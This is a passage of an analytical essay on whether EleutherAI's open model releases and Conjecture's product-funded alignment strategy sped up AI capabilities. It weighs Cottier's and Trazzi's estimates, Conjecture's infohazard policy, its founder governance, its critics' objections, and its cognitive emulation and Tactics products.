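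Pythia drew more interest than the partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B, which nobody had seriously asked for. Having to request those copies may have put people off, and Pythia was easier to use and came in many sizes. But the comparison weakens the case for having released ever larger models. Much of the safety research used models that were small for their time, and small models are the least help to anyone trying to catch up with the frontier.

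Belrose wrote that she "definitely couldn't have done" much of her work without EleutherAI's computing and volunteers. That support came from the organization, and another group could have provided it for work on somebody else's model.

#### How long the advantage lasted

Without EleutherAI, safety researchers would have had other open models before long. FairSeq Dense, a 13-billion-parameter model, was already public when GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022, so GPT-J's advantage in size had lasted less than eight months. Meta offered OPT-175B to approved researchers in May, and GLM-130B became widely available in August. GPT-NeoX-20B therefore gave approved researchers about three months with a larger model than they would otherwise have had, and everyone else about six. It was also cheaper to run than the larger models that followed, so its practical advantage lasted somewhat longer.

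This calculation probably understates both the credit and the blame EleutherAI deserves, because it assumes the later models would have arrived on the same dates without the group. Meta used the Pile, and two EleutherAI members worked on BLOOM, a 2022 open model from the BigScience research workshop. Both projects were part of a reaction against closed models, and EleutherAI was the first prominent participant in that reaction. If EleutherAI sped up these later models, both the research benefit and the diffusion lasted longer than the release dates suggest.

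#### The institute's own figures

EleutherAI now says its models have been downloaded over 100 million times and its research has resulted in over 200 papers. When it announced its nonprofit institute, it counted 28 papers and 10 code releases from the previous 18 months. These figures are self-reported. The download total can include repeat downloads by one person or automated system, and it does not distinguish interpretability research from chatbot development.

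The count of 200 papers has a similar problem, because it covers any research EleutherAI took some part in. When EleutherAI's head listed a paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into more readable parts, as recent work of the institute, another researcher was surprised. He thought people at Apollo Research had done most of the work and EleutherAI had supplied computing. He was told that the project had moved to an EleutherAI channel and that three of the five authors had chosen to list the institute as an affiliation, which is a fair way for an open collective to assign credit.

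Not all of the 200 are about safety either. The institute's Evaluation Harness, which it calls the standard tool for measuring open models, is as useful to a company improving a model as to a researcher looking for dangers. A shared tool prevents some of the confusion that different scoring methods cause. While testing GPT-NeoX-20B, the volunteers found that scoring the text of a multiple-choice answer, instead of its letter, raised results by about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

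### Two funders and two decisions

Two grantmakers concerned with AI risk reached different decisions on EleutherAI. One, the Long-Term Future Fund, rejected Leahy's application because the work looked to its members mostly like capabilities research. One member said the fund also told Leahy that it would be quite interested in funding alignment research by some of the same people.

Later Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research. EleutherAI's head said the process was easy. By his account, the two sides spent about half an hour clarifying EleutherAI's research agenda and another half hour discussing what it wanted to do next, and projects such as the tuned lens convinced Open Philanthropy.

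The funders were judging different work, so the second decision was not a correction of the first. The grant paid for work that the Long-Term Future Fund had said it would consider. EleutherAI had also changed in the meantime. In its history of the first year, it called safety a main motive throughout. But it wrote in a later post on its alignment work that it had at first concentrated on open-source research, and that many core members thought alignment was important but it was not the primary focus. According to that post, the fund's description was accurate when it was made.

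The same post sets a test that the early collective lacked: members should believe that a project will not, on balance, increase existential risk from AI, and should check this even for projects that look like alignment research. By the time of the post, EleutherAI also had less reason to train large models, because others were releasing them. Its current safety program studies how to build safeguards into open-weight models that still work after users download and retrain the models. Open releases, including EleutherAI's own, helped create this problem.

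The $2.6 million is also relevant to the claim that grants cannot pay for this research. It is less than half of the $6 million that Cottier estimated for OPT-175B, so it would not have covered a replication of GPT-3, but it did pay for three years of interpretability research on existing models. A defender of the releases can fairly answer that somebody had to pay for those models first.

### Cottier's estimates of the speedup

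For the Rethink Priorities case studies, Cottier examined nine large language models, including GPT-NeoX-20B, although it did not meet his definition of a GPT-3-like model. He recorded what each developer had published and when, read papers, code histories and training logs, and consulted people who had worked on such models. He then gave a best guess for each effect, usually with a 90% interval, a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

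One of his calculations illustrates how much judgment this involved. To find out what GPT-3's published training settings were worth to a copier, he first estimated how much of a project's computing goes into finding good settings. His own intuition was 35%, and an engineer at an industrial laboratory said perhaps 10%. He gave the engineer's figure three times the weight of his own:

(3 × 10% + 35%) / 4 ≈ 16%

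He then halved the result to reach his estimate of 8%, because other published settings would have given a copier some help anyway. Anyone who trusts the engineer less can redo the calculation, but the estimate is based on two people's impressions and a rough halving.

His estimates for late open releases came from the same kind of reasoning:

| What developers released | Effect | Cottier's estimate |
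|---|---|---|
| Training code for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM | Earlier releases by the top developers | At most one month (90% confidence) |
| Access to OPT-175B and BLOOM | Faster progress on particular tasks | 0.5 months (90% interval 0 to 2) |
| Access to OPT-175B and BLOOM | More research on such models | At least double the output |

Cottier expected little from the first item because the top developers already had private code that did the same job. The second item covers improvements people make to a finished model with better prompts or extra training for a task like summarizing. He expected almost no effect on the general abilities that come from more computing and data, because studying a finished model does not help anyone obtain processors. He also thought OpenAI's API already met many researchers' needs.

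Neither of his estimates about access directly concerns EleutherAI's weights, and a model as small as GPT-NeoX-20B should have had even less effect. Based on these case studies, EleutherAI's language models did very little to speed up progress at the frontier, but the case studies are one analyst's judgments from 2022, and he said he was highly uncertain about them.

Cottier gave a 70% chance that, for at least five years, some developer would stay within a year of the best language models and want to share what it had. The *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed by less than a year, which fits his forecast. But he had explained open models' small effect on leading developers partly by a longer delay, since the open copies of GPT-3 arrived about two years late. With a shorter delay, a release is more likely to contain something a leader hasn't worked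 out. Cottier wrote that open code would be significant if it contained major efficiency improvements new to the top developers, though he had found no such case in 2022.

His other reason, that leaders lack processors and skilled people rather than other groups' weights, still applies when the gap is short. The one-month limit therefore seems sound for the models EleutherAI released but a poor guide to what a newer open model might do. The half-month estimate needs a different adjustment, because removing any one open model changes less when many exist. All of them together, though, may speed up work on particular tasks by much more than two weeks.

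### Trazzi's sum

Cottier estimated delays and left open whether the releases did more good than harm. Michaël Trazzi, who had interviewed Leahy for three hours and talked at length with someone who worked on GPT-J, tried to answer that question in 2022. His unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so that −1 means harm equal to one such paper and +1 an equal amount of good. For each of eight effects he gave a range that he thought 80% likely to contain the truth. The midpoints in this table are added for the arithmetic:

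| Effect | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Interesting researchers in larger models | −0.1 | −0.025 | −0.0625 |
| Future open models using the same infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| *Releases and scaling, total* | *−1.9* | *−0.025* | *−0.9625* |
| Interesting machine learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
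| Core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in existing models | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A shared place for both groups to talk | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.575 |
| *People and community, total* | *0.9* | *3.3* | *2.1* |
| **All eight** | **−1** | **3.275** | **1.1375** |

Trazzi concluded that EleutherAI was plausibly good on balance. In Trazzi's estimates, all of the net good comes from people and community. The combined range for releases and scaling is entirely negative, even though Trazzi counted GPT-J's use in interpretability research as a benefit.

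He added up the low ends and the high ends separately, and admitted that probabilities don't work that way. The method gives a correct 80% range only if the errors are perfectly correlated, so that if one effect is at the bottom of its range, all eight are. If the errors are independent and follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve), some estimates will be too high while others are too low, and they partly cancel. In that case the half-widths of the ranges combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

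√(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

The total is then 1.14 ± 0.84, or about 0.3 to 2.0, and the implied chance that EleutherAI did net harm falls from about 25% to about 4%.

The better statistics make Trazzi's conclusion look stronger than it is. His errors are surely not independent, because someone who overestimates how far a chat server can change researchers' minds will overestimate most of the second group at once. The entries in that group also overlap, so a machine learning researcher who became interested in alignment by talking to people on the server could be counted under both the first heading and the last. If the values for people and community are too high by a factor of a little over two, the midpoint of the sum drops to zero, and no calculation with the ranges would reveal the mistake.

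Trazzi's estimates can be roughly converted into time using Cottier's guess that GPT-3's publication brought similar models forward by six months. If that were the paper's only harm, Trazzi's midpoint for the Pile would equal six weeks of acceleration, well above what Cottier's estimates suggest for a company like Meta. The career changes of four people would offset almost four months. That could be true if their later research was very good, but in 2022 Trazzi had little of that research to judge by. His list also omits Pythia and Stability AI, which might have been the largest negative entry.

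The sum also combines decisions that EleutherAI could have made separately. Someone deciding whether to publish a model should count only the benefits that depend on publishing it. If EleutherAI could have trained its models in the open and attracted the same people while keeping the weights private, then the second group of benefits does not justify the releases, and Trazzi's own figures count against them. He doubted that this was possible, because it would have meant telling volunteers after months of unpaid work that nobody would use the result. It was not possible for GPT-NeoX-20B, because CoreWeave had supplied the processors on the condition that EleutherAI publish the weights.

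## Conjecture's 2022 plan to fund alignment research with software

Connor Leahy and Sid Black started Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a company of more than 30 people working on the cryptocurrency Tezos. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI or had been independent alignment researchers. The founders started a company instead of looking for more computers for EleutherAI because they thought alignment needed an organization that could coordinate its research, and because EleutherAI, as an open collective, had found it hard to keep a discovery private.

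Conjecture (2022) announced its plans on April 8. Its investors included Nat Friedman, who had also supported EleutherAI; Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe; the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture argued that a company with products could raise money quickly and still leave its researchers free. If many investors were interested, the founders could choose those who supported the mission and could offer researchers several years of security. In an interview later that year, Leahy added that a successful business can sustain itself for a long time and hire more easily.

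### From a language model to a research budget

The day after the announcement an employee, adamShimi (2022), in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, invited the public to ask questions for a weekend. Put together, Leahy's answers describe this plan:

1. Conjecture trains its own language models, close to the best in existence but no better.
2. It puts internal APIs on the models, so that staff can use them without knowing how to train or run them.
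3. Separate product teams build prototypes on these APIs, try them out, and turn the most popular ones into software that customers pay for by subscription.
4. The income pays for alignment research.

The company planned to spend its first few months on models and infrastructure, then build prototypes. Leahy had not chosen a product. It might be access to useful models, a set of interpretability tools, or finished software for businesses, and he expected most of the profitable ideas to be fairly boring. He could wait because his investors wanted progress more than profit. He wrote that they would not have thought it smart to settle on a main product yet because AI was changing so fast.

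Leahy wanted Conjecture to be able, within five years, to spend a billion dollars on many teams of three to ten people, each trying a different approach to alignment. If a researcher costs a hypothetical $500,000 a year, including computing, a billion dollars would fund 400 researchers for five years. Leahy expected a shortage of talent to limit this growth more than anything else. In the interview, however, he said he had already found people he wanted to hire and had no money to hire them.

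### Perez's objections and Leahy's answers

Ethan Perez, a researcher who worked on the safety of language models, asked why Conjecture thought products would help. He said there seemed to be plenty of money available from donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He also said that products take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and that profitable ones are especially likely to make race dynamics worse.

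#### Whether donors had enough money

Leahy replied that the funds were good at making small and medium-sized grants, but that Conjecture had wanted at least $10 million as soon as possible. Grantmakers were generally not interested in giving that much, especially to an unproven team with unusual ideas, and they imposed more hurdles and conditions than Silicon Valley investors did. FTX's charitable fund, which Perez had suggested as a source, did not exist when the founders were starting out.

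Later events mostly support Leahy's view on the size of grants. Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reports that the company courted the usual alignment funders anyway. This took senior staff away from research, and spending a few months shaping the research to impress funders slowed it down. The company concluded that it should have started on products earlier and put more effort into raising venture capital. FTX collapsed the same month the retrospective was published, and much of the donor money Perez had in mind was lost.

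A grantmaker could instead suggest that the funders held back because they doubted the research. If so, the investors' easier terms had a downside, because a condition on a grant can be a safety check, and a venture capitalist has little reason to ask whether a project will speed up AI.

Leahy called his reasoning "a contingent truth, not an absolute one". He wrote that the strategy would of course change if Open Philanthropy and FTX contracted Conjecture to do alignment work for $200 million a year. Such a contract was unlikely, since that is about 230 times the yearly amount Open Philanthropy later recommended for EleutherAI's interpretability research. But the remark shows that Leahy wanted products mainly for the money they would bring in. He did not say what smaller sum would have been enough.

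#### Whether products would take resources from research

Leahy's answer to this was the internal API, which would let product teams write software without much help from the engineers who trained the models. Asked what share of the staff would work on products, he gave no figure, but he did not expect product work to take people who could be doing alignment research.

This arrangement protects the engineers' time more than the budget. Until a product earns money, its developers' salaries come out of the same investment as the researchers', and the founders have to manage both groups. In November 2022 Conjecture was only beginning to build a product team. It planned to give product work a separate brand, Lemma Labs, but keep it on the company's shared infrastructure.

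Separating the teams also gives up much of the benefit of customer feedback, because very little of what product developers hear will reach the researchers. The plan therefore depended almost entirely on income. Leahy said, however, that while Conjecture's conceptual researchers would not work with products in mind, sufficiently good research would yield useful by-products for the business. A critic would worry about these by-products because they turn alignment results into more useful AI.

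#### Whether profitable products had to feed a race

Leahy disagreed. He wrote that competition on capabilities was extremely steep and not in Conjecture's interest, and that existing models already offered "unlimited potential for products". The company would instead compete on how reliably it could build and test new product ideas. He thought even the word "competition" was misleading, because many more companies could follow the same strategy and make a massive profit without interfering with each other.

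This is a good answer to the fear that Conjecture would have to outbuild OpenAI to survive, but a poor one to the fear that its success would draw more money into AI. If Leahy was right that dozens of small companies could get rich from the models of 2022, investors would notice, and some would put money into the developers training the next models. The better the plan worked, the stronger this effect would be. Conjecture's own share would probably be small, but Leahy was describing a strategy with room for many companies, and their combined effect might not be small.

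Conjecture's website described it as an artificial general intelligence company, meaning one concerned with AI that can do most of what people can do. A commenter named Ofer asked how it would prove to other such companies that it was not competing with them. Leahy said the wording was overzealous and would change. He admitted that he had no concrete way to signal the company's intentions beyond stating them and acting on them publicly. This is a weakness, because whether companies race depends on what they believe about their rivals.

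### Close to the frontier but not past it

In its announcement, Conjecture promised to "train and study state-of-the-art models without pushing the capabilities frontier". Perez asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, and Leahy answered that Redwood, as far as he knew, used models that others had trained and published. Conjecture would train its own for three reasons. Doing so would let it control the experiments, for example by training the same kind of model at several sizes. Some properties might appear only in models close to the best, and most of those were private. Such models would also help Conjecture make better products.

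These statements don't contradict each other. A company can train a model as good as last year's best without advancing the frontier, and if it keeps the weights private, it hardly adds to diffusion either. But researchers can study an old model for years (the 2022 ROME paper used GPT-2), while customers compare a product with whatever else they can buy that month. Leahy wrote that "keeping up with the pace" of progress would be more than enough for new products, but much richer companies were setting that pace.

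Even staying two years behind could become expensive. As a rough example, suppose a follower's first model costs as much as Meta's OPT-175B and the cost triples each year (an invented rate). The follower would spend $6 million in the first year, $18 million in the second and $54 million in the third. Conjecture's $10 million would have covered the first year's model and left little for anything else. To pay for the next one, the company would have needed much more income from customers or new investors, and both groups would probably have wanted a better model.

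Leahy's two claims about products are also in tension. If existing capabilities were enough for endless products, Conjecture could have rented another company's model through an API and had little commercial reason to train its own. If models close to the frontier made products much better, customers would want the next generation too. The research reasons for training models are stronger, and they would apply equally to a company that sold nothing.

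In November 2022 Conjecture repeated its commitment in slightly different terms, saying that it would not build models beyond the state of the art for its products. This limits how capable the company's own models can be, but its engineers might still discover new methods while building them, and a method that trains a small model faster may also work on a large one.

### Who could hold the founders to the plan

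Conjecture's main protection against commercial pressure was its founders' control of the company. Leahy said that they held a supermajority of the voting shares and intended to keep it indefinitely, even if the company went public. He held the only board seat and would have a triple vote if the board grew. When a reader asked whether shareholders could sue if the company acted against their financial interests, Leahy replied that the founders had been very upfront with investors about never giving up control, but he did not address lawsuits.

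Control of this kind stops investors from forcing the company to train a stronger model, but they can still refuse to fund the company for another year. A startup without much income has to care about that whether or not its investors can vote. Founder control also doesn't protect anyone from the founders. When a commenter asked what would keep Conjecture loyal to humanity if it were the first to build a powerful aligned system, Leahy said that people had no reliable way to guarantee this and that most attempts were "security theater". He offered his record and a pledge to remain in control. His answer was candid, but it required outsiders to trust the judgment of one man, who had changed his mind about releasing models before.

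Conjecture also promised to ask many alignment researchers for feedback on the risks of a product before releasing it. This was sensible, but in its announcement Conjecture did not name the researchers, define what would count as too risky, or give anyone a veto. Leahy wrote in the question session that the community's approval was a useful signal but "not the whole story". A reviewer can also more easily judge whether one product is dangerous to use than whether its success will bring more investment into AI.

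The founders broke more clearly with EleutherAI's practice on weights. Conjecture would not publish its models by default, though it might make exceptions after asking outside researchers. Leahy still defended EleutherAI's releases, but said secrecy by default would force the company to think about each result beforehand instead of trying to repair the damage afterwards. Withholding weights closed off the most direct path of spillover, but it also meant that outside safety researchers, for whose sake EleutherAI said it had released its models, would have no weights to study unless Conjecture made an exception. One questioner also pointed out that academics who need publications have less reason to work with a company that prefers not to publish.

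### The infohazard policy

Leahy expected Conjecture to make discoveries that other developers could use. In a comment on the April announcement, he wrote that serious alignment work on current models was "almost guaranteed" to turn up ideas that increase capabilities. He explained that one of the main limits on a model's usefulness may be that it doesn't do what people want, so even partial progress on alignment can make it more useful. In adamShimi's question session, he gave the example of interpretability work that reveals obvious ways to train models more efficiently.

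This is a striking admission from a company whose purpose was alignment, although it applies just as well to a charity doing the same research. Conjecture's response was an infohazard policy, a set of rules on who may learn of a result that could do harm if it spread. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which the company published on July 29, sorts projects into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it becomes more open |
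|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organization | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Not applicable |

Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as secret. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and the coordinator, Leahy, had to justify a refusal. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior managers, would be fired. Conjecture did not want employees to lose standing among colleagues for keeping work secret. In the interview, Leahy contrasted this with DeepMind, where he had heard that safety staff wanted to keep the Chinchilla result secret and met resistance from colleagues working on capabilities.

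The company used a calculation to justify sharing secrets only within small groups. If each person keeps every secret with probability *p*, and people leak independently, then *n* people all keep them with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 95%, that probability is about 21% for 30 people and about 77% for a project of five.

Dividing the 30 people into six projects of five limits the damage from each leak, because a leak gives away one project instead of six. But it doesn't make leaks less likely. If each person is as reliable as before, the chance that nobody in the company leaks anything is still 21%.

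The policy had some practical weaknesses. Conjecture designed it mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to later rules. The company had considered several outside reviewers, including the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but none had confirmed by the time it published the policy. It also acknowledged that secrecy would be emotionally hard on young employees who mostly socialized with each other, and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to talk.

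One reader who commented on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* warned that waiting for outside reviewers could stretch a decision from days to months. The same reader worried that if only Leahy knew every secret, he would have nobody to discuss the whole strategy with, and suggested that at least two people should know everything. A second person with full knowledge would also have been a modest check on Leahy, because a chief executive who must find revenue has an interest in how the company classifies a profitable discovery.

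Outsiders could not easily tell whether the policy worked. During the April session, a reader asked Leahy whether interpretability tools would still work on more general systems. He said they would, but that explaining why might be infohazardous, so he wanted an internal review first. Another reader later asked what the review had found, and nobody at Conjecture replied in the thread. Conjecture may have had a good reason for this, but a company with nothing worth hiding could have behaved the same way.

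The policy covered only information that directly concerned progress toward artificial general intelligence, but this included more than new methods. Conjecture also considered it an infohazard to reveal that it was using, or was merely interested in, a published technique for training models faster, because the news would draw attention to the technique. The same reasoning applies to popular products built on language models, which draw attention to how much money such models can make, but the policy had no rule about this.

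It also restricted who could know about a method but not how Conjecture could use it. The company could have used a secret discovery to train a better model and then sold software built on that model. Competitors would not have learned the method, but they could have seen from the product that an improvement was possible. Leahy's argument about GPT-3 implies that this knowledge is the most important part of a secret.

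## Conjecture's products and the dispute over their side effects

In early 2023, Conjecture released its first product, a subscription service called Verbalize that transcribed recorded speech. When Leahy described the company's plans the year before, he had expected this sort of fairly boring software to make money.

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They found Verbalize easy to use but no more powerful than existing open models such as Whisper, a speech recognition model whose weights OpenAI had published. This was only an impression, since they knew of no detailed comparison. They also doubted that Verbalize had sold well, although it was only a few months old.

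The critics counted at least 22 employees, up from four in late 2021, and estimated that about a third of them, or roughly seven people, worked on products. Conjecture had raised about $10 million in 2022, and the critics knew of no later round. If each employee cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), a staff of 22 would use up $10 million in about 27 months, excluding computing costs. Conjecture therefore needed customers or new investors fairly soon. According to the critics, it had tried to raise a second round from investors connected with effective altruism, but the round largely failed and the company went back to seeking venture capital. They attributed its slower growth in 2023 to the same shortage of money.

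### What the critics expected a successful product to do

The critics considered Conjecture's plan less harmful than OpenAI's approach of directly improving the best language models. They worried about what would happen if the plan worked:

1. Conjecture finds a product that sells.
2. A competitor copies it, which is probably easy.
3. The competitor builds its copy on a state-of-the-art model, for example through OpenAI's API, and ends up with the better product.
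4. To keep up, Conjecture either trains a state-of-the-art model itself, which adds to race dynamics, or rents one from a competitor, which gives that competitor more revenue.

This outcome could happen without anyone at Conjecture wanting it. Leahy had argued in 2022 that existing models could support endless products, so the company could earn money without pushing the frontier. But competitors could also build products on those models, and they had not promised to stay behind the frontier.

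The critics also expected any commercially viable product built on language models to draw investment to the whole field. This could happen even if nobody copied the product and Conjecture never trained a stronger model.

They allowed for exceptions if a product was too intricate for competitors to copy easily, or if Conjecture's own models were good enough for the job. They saw no sign that Verbalize was such a product, and they invited the company to show its plans to both its investors and safety researchers.

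Verbalize had no known success that others could copy. If anything, Conjecture entered the market late, since the critics themselves listed Otter, Fireflies and Gong as existing competitors.

The step in which a competitor rents a stronger model also fits transcription badly. OpenAI had published Whisper's weights, so a competitor could have run a model about as good as Verbalize's without paying OpenAI, and so could Conjecture. The critics considered only training a stronger model or renting one, but a company doesn't need to do either when the best model for a job is free. Verbalize also gave investors little new information about how profitable AI could be, because several companies already sold similar services and ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier.

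So Verbalize probably had no measurable effect on the frontier. That doesn't refute the critics, because they were predicting what would happen if it succeeded, and it didn't. A fair test of their prediction would need a product that people wanted to copy.

Readers of the critique disagreed about how much a possible harm should count. One defended the critics, arguing that companies without special safeguards usually behave like other companies, so calling net harm plausible was a modest claim. Another replied that almost any alignment organization could plausibly do net harm, since an interpretability breakthrough at Redwood Research, for example, might lead to large capability gains. The second reader had the better argument, because the critics described a believable mechanism but never estimated how much harm it would cause, and without an estimate nobody can weigh that harm against the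 value of the research.

### Did the investors care only about profit?

The pressure on Conjecture to sell products came partly from its investors. The critics wrote that many of them seemed to have little interest in alignment, so the company would have to show them a path to profit before it could raise more money.

One commenter, who had talked with current and former employees, asked how the critics could know this and whether they had spoken to the investors. The commenter argued that people who invest their own money often act partly on conviction, and that these backers seemed fairly sympathetic to safety by venture capital standards. Another commenter thought it reasonable to assume, until somebody shows otherwise, that venture capitalists want profit.

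The critics replied with the example of Nat Friedman. They wrote that he had expressed skepticism about AI safety and strongly favored open source, which fit poorly with Conjecture's secrecy. They also relied on confidential sources, who described an investor pitch centered on products. The first commenter had heard from staff that the investors knew very well that the company existed to reduce the risk from AI. Both accounts could be true, since an investor can know a founder's purpose and still invest because of the product. The commenter eventually admitted to not knowing which side was right, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

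The answer probably matters less than either side thought. Even if investors who cared deeply about safety had been willing to lose their $10 million, Conjecture would have needed more money within a few years and would have had to persuade new investors to provide it. Its best evidence by then would have been sales or impressive research.

The critics recommended that nobody give Conjecture more money until it had dealt with their concerns. By their own account, though, the failed funding round had already pushed the company toward venture capital. Refusing to fund a company because of its commercial incentives may therefore strengthen those incentives. The critics would answer that they had other reasons to refuse, above all the quality of the research, but this effect still matters to a funder who worries mainly about spillover.

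### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's executives declined to answer the critique point by point. They considered it one-sided and partly out of date. On acceleration, however, they argued that the critics had blamed the wrong cause.

Conjecture's executives argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because they had always wanted to, not because investors or the market demanded it. Conjecture pointed to the stated aims of OpenAI and DeepMind, and to a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model orders of magnitude larger than its competitors' models. It added that none of these companies' leaders had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Leahy had signed it. The executives concluded that anyone who wanted to slow the race should oppose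 those companies and push for a ban on superintelligence.

This is a serious point about counterfactual acceleration, because a small company's sales could hardly speed up the leading developers if they would continue regardless of the market. It also explains why a critic might reasonably spend more time on Anthropic than on a transcription service. The critics agreed that Conjecture had contributed far less to race dynamics than OpenAI or Anthropic.

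But even a developer determined to build superintelligence needs investors to pay for the processors, and how much they will spend affects how fast the developer can go. Conjecture's own evidence shows this, because the Anthropic document was an appeal for money. Demonstrations can also change what developers want to build, as GPT-3 did at Google and DeepMind.

The reply also did not answer the critics' argument about Conjecture itself. They had asked what the company would do if a competitor used a stronger model to take its customers, and the motives of OpenAI's founders are irrelevant to that question. The critics made roughly this objection when they wrote that their concerns about other laboratories did not erase their concerns about Conjecture.

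The two sides propose different remedies because they disagree about what drives the race. If a few companies' intentions drive it, the natural response is a law against what they are building, but if money matters too, it also makes sense to ask how each new company will behave under commercial pressure.

### An outside board

The critics suggested changing who controlled Conjecture. Its founders held most of the votes, and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. The critics thought this notably worse than OpenAI's arrangement, which capped investors' profits and gave a nonprofit control of the business.

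They recommended "springing governance", in which Conjecture would choose a trigger in advance, such as signs that artificial general intelligence was imminent or total investment reaching a set amount. When the trigger was met, an independent board of outside advisers would take over the voting rights, while the founders and investors would keep their financial stakes.

This arrangement has a clear advantage over the founder control that Conjecture relied on. The founders would give up power when keeping it became most dangerous and most profitable, and they would have agreed to do so before they knew how profitable it would be.

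Choosing a trigger is difficult. An accountant can check whether investment has passed $100 million, but people who have worked on AI for years disagree about whether general intelligence is near. If the founders decided when it was near, they would also decide when to give up their own power. A financial trigger avoids this problem, but it may not take effect if a company makes a dangerous discovery with little money. A threshold far above the $10 million that Conjecture is known to have raised might never have taken effect.

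A board also could not remove the commercial pressure, since it could refuse to train a larger model but could not make customers buy a weaker product. The proposal would have been most useful if Conjecture had succeeded, because the company would then have had enough money to join the race and the board could still have stopped it.

### Selling cognitive emulation

Conjecture had begun to develop a different kind of product before the critique appeared. Its cognitive emulation (CoEm) program, which grew out of ideas from the late summer of 2022, aimed to build bounded AI systems that reason in steps a person can follow. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) presented the approach to potential customers as AI whose work they could read, check and correct.

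The method breaks a task into small pieces of reasoning. Language models trained for specific purposes handle some pieces, and ordinary software handles the rest. If a company wants to check invoices, for example, one model finds the total on the invoice, ordinary code compares it with the order, and another model drafts a question to the supplier if the numbers differ. An employee can read each step and change the one that goes wrong. A single large model might do the whole job at once, but the employee would have a harder time finding out why it made a mistake.

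Conjecture intended this design to avoid what it considered the most dangerous features of AI development. The design would use language models sparingly, keep a person involved, and avoid both autonomous agents and ever-larger models. The company accepted that the result would be less powerful than superintelligence and considered this the purpose of the design.

Leahy wrote in *2 Years* (2024) that by February 2024 the company was "all in" on the program. It had 20 employees and was working with its first enterprise customers, though Leahy named none of them and gave no revenue figures. He argued that businesses want a system that reliably follows instructions, so they would buy the safer product. A CoEm system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but it would do ten simple tasks in order every time.

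Reliability of this kind is valuable because errors compound over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the hundred-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a customer automate a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

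This also shows why CoEm could still have caused spillover. A method that makes language models dependable enough for long tasks advances what AI can do, even if its inventors wanted it for control. Other developers could apply it to stronger models and leave out the person who checks the steps. Leahy had warned in 2022 that partial progress on alignment can make models more useful, and a working CoEm would have been a good example.

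Leahy went further, writing that the components worked with perfect accuracy and that a system able to do a task once could repeat it any number of times without fault. He published no test results with the claim. The claim is extraordinary for anything that contains a language model, and it is safer to read it as a statement of the goal.

If CoEm had worked, it might have fit the critics' exception for products that are hard to copy. Its advantage would have come from the structure around the model, so a competitor could not have matched it just by renting a better model. That advantage might not have lasted, because a competitor could eventually have copied the structure, and each new frontier model might have made more of it unnecessary.

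#### Tactics

The public product of this work was Tactics, a platform for programmers that Leahy and Alfour (2024) introduced in December 2024 in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. A "tactic" was a short program that could prompt a language model and use the answer in the next step. The platform put each tactic online as an API and handled databases, logins and other routine tasks. Leahy and Alfour explained that these tasks had repeatedly slowed their researchers down more than any lack of ideas.

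Conjecture also designed its own programming language for this, called CTAC. It borrowed from a language that mathematicians use to guide a computer through a proof, in which a single keyword can try a step and undo it if it fails. Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI, such as one that looks at what a program has just done and stops the program until a person has checked. Leahy and Alfour described CTAC as an early proof of concept.

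Tactics is a better test of part of the critics' argument than Verbalize. Its advertised features included switching between model providers and managing API keys, the credentials customers use for paid access to a model. In 2022 Leahy had planned to build products on Conjecture's own models. Two years later the company was selling a tool that helped customers use other companies' models, which is close to the critics' prediction that Conjecture might send revenue to its competitors.

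The spillover from Conjecture's Tactics was probably small. The *Tactics* product page was still advertising for new partners in August 2025, which suggests the product did not have many customers. Many of those customers would have paid to use the same models through another tool anyway, so only the extra use that Tactics caused counts as spillover.

The other half of the critics' prediction, that Conjecture would probably get stuck developing products and turn to scaling language models, did not come true. Instead, the company moved further toward adapting existing models. In the roadmap, Leahy and Alfour described an "empty" language model that would first learn patterns without facts, so that its makers could add knowledge piece by piece and check what it learned from each addition. They wrote that such a model was too expensive for them to develop, so their research concentrated on fine-tuning,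 which gives a finished model a comparatively small amount of extra training.

Lack of money probably did more to keep the product harmless than the founders' voting control or any published safeguard. The critics had assumed that commercial pressure would push the company toward larger models, but a company can build those only if somebody pays for the processors. This outcome does little to support the original plan, because the product was supposed to fund alignment research and stayed harmless partly because it didn't bring in that money.

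Conjecture was winding down by March 2026, when Leahy published a retrospective on it. He stopped running the company and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Conjecture's *Our Story* page was still online in June but had evidently not been updated, as it described a dedicated team building both CoEm and "state of the art" language models.

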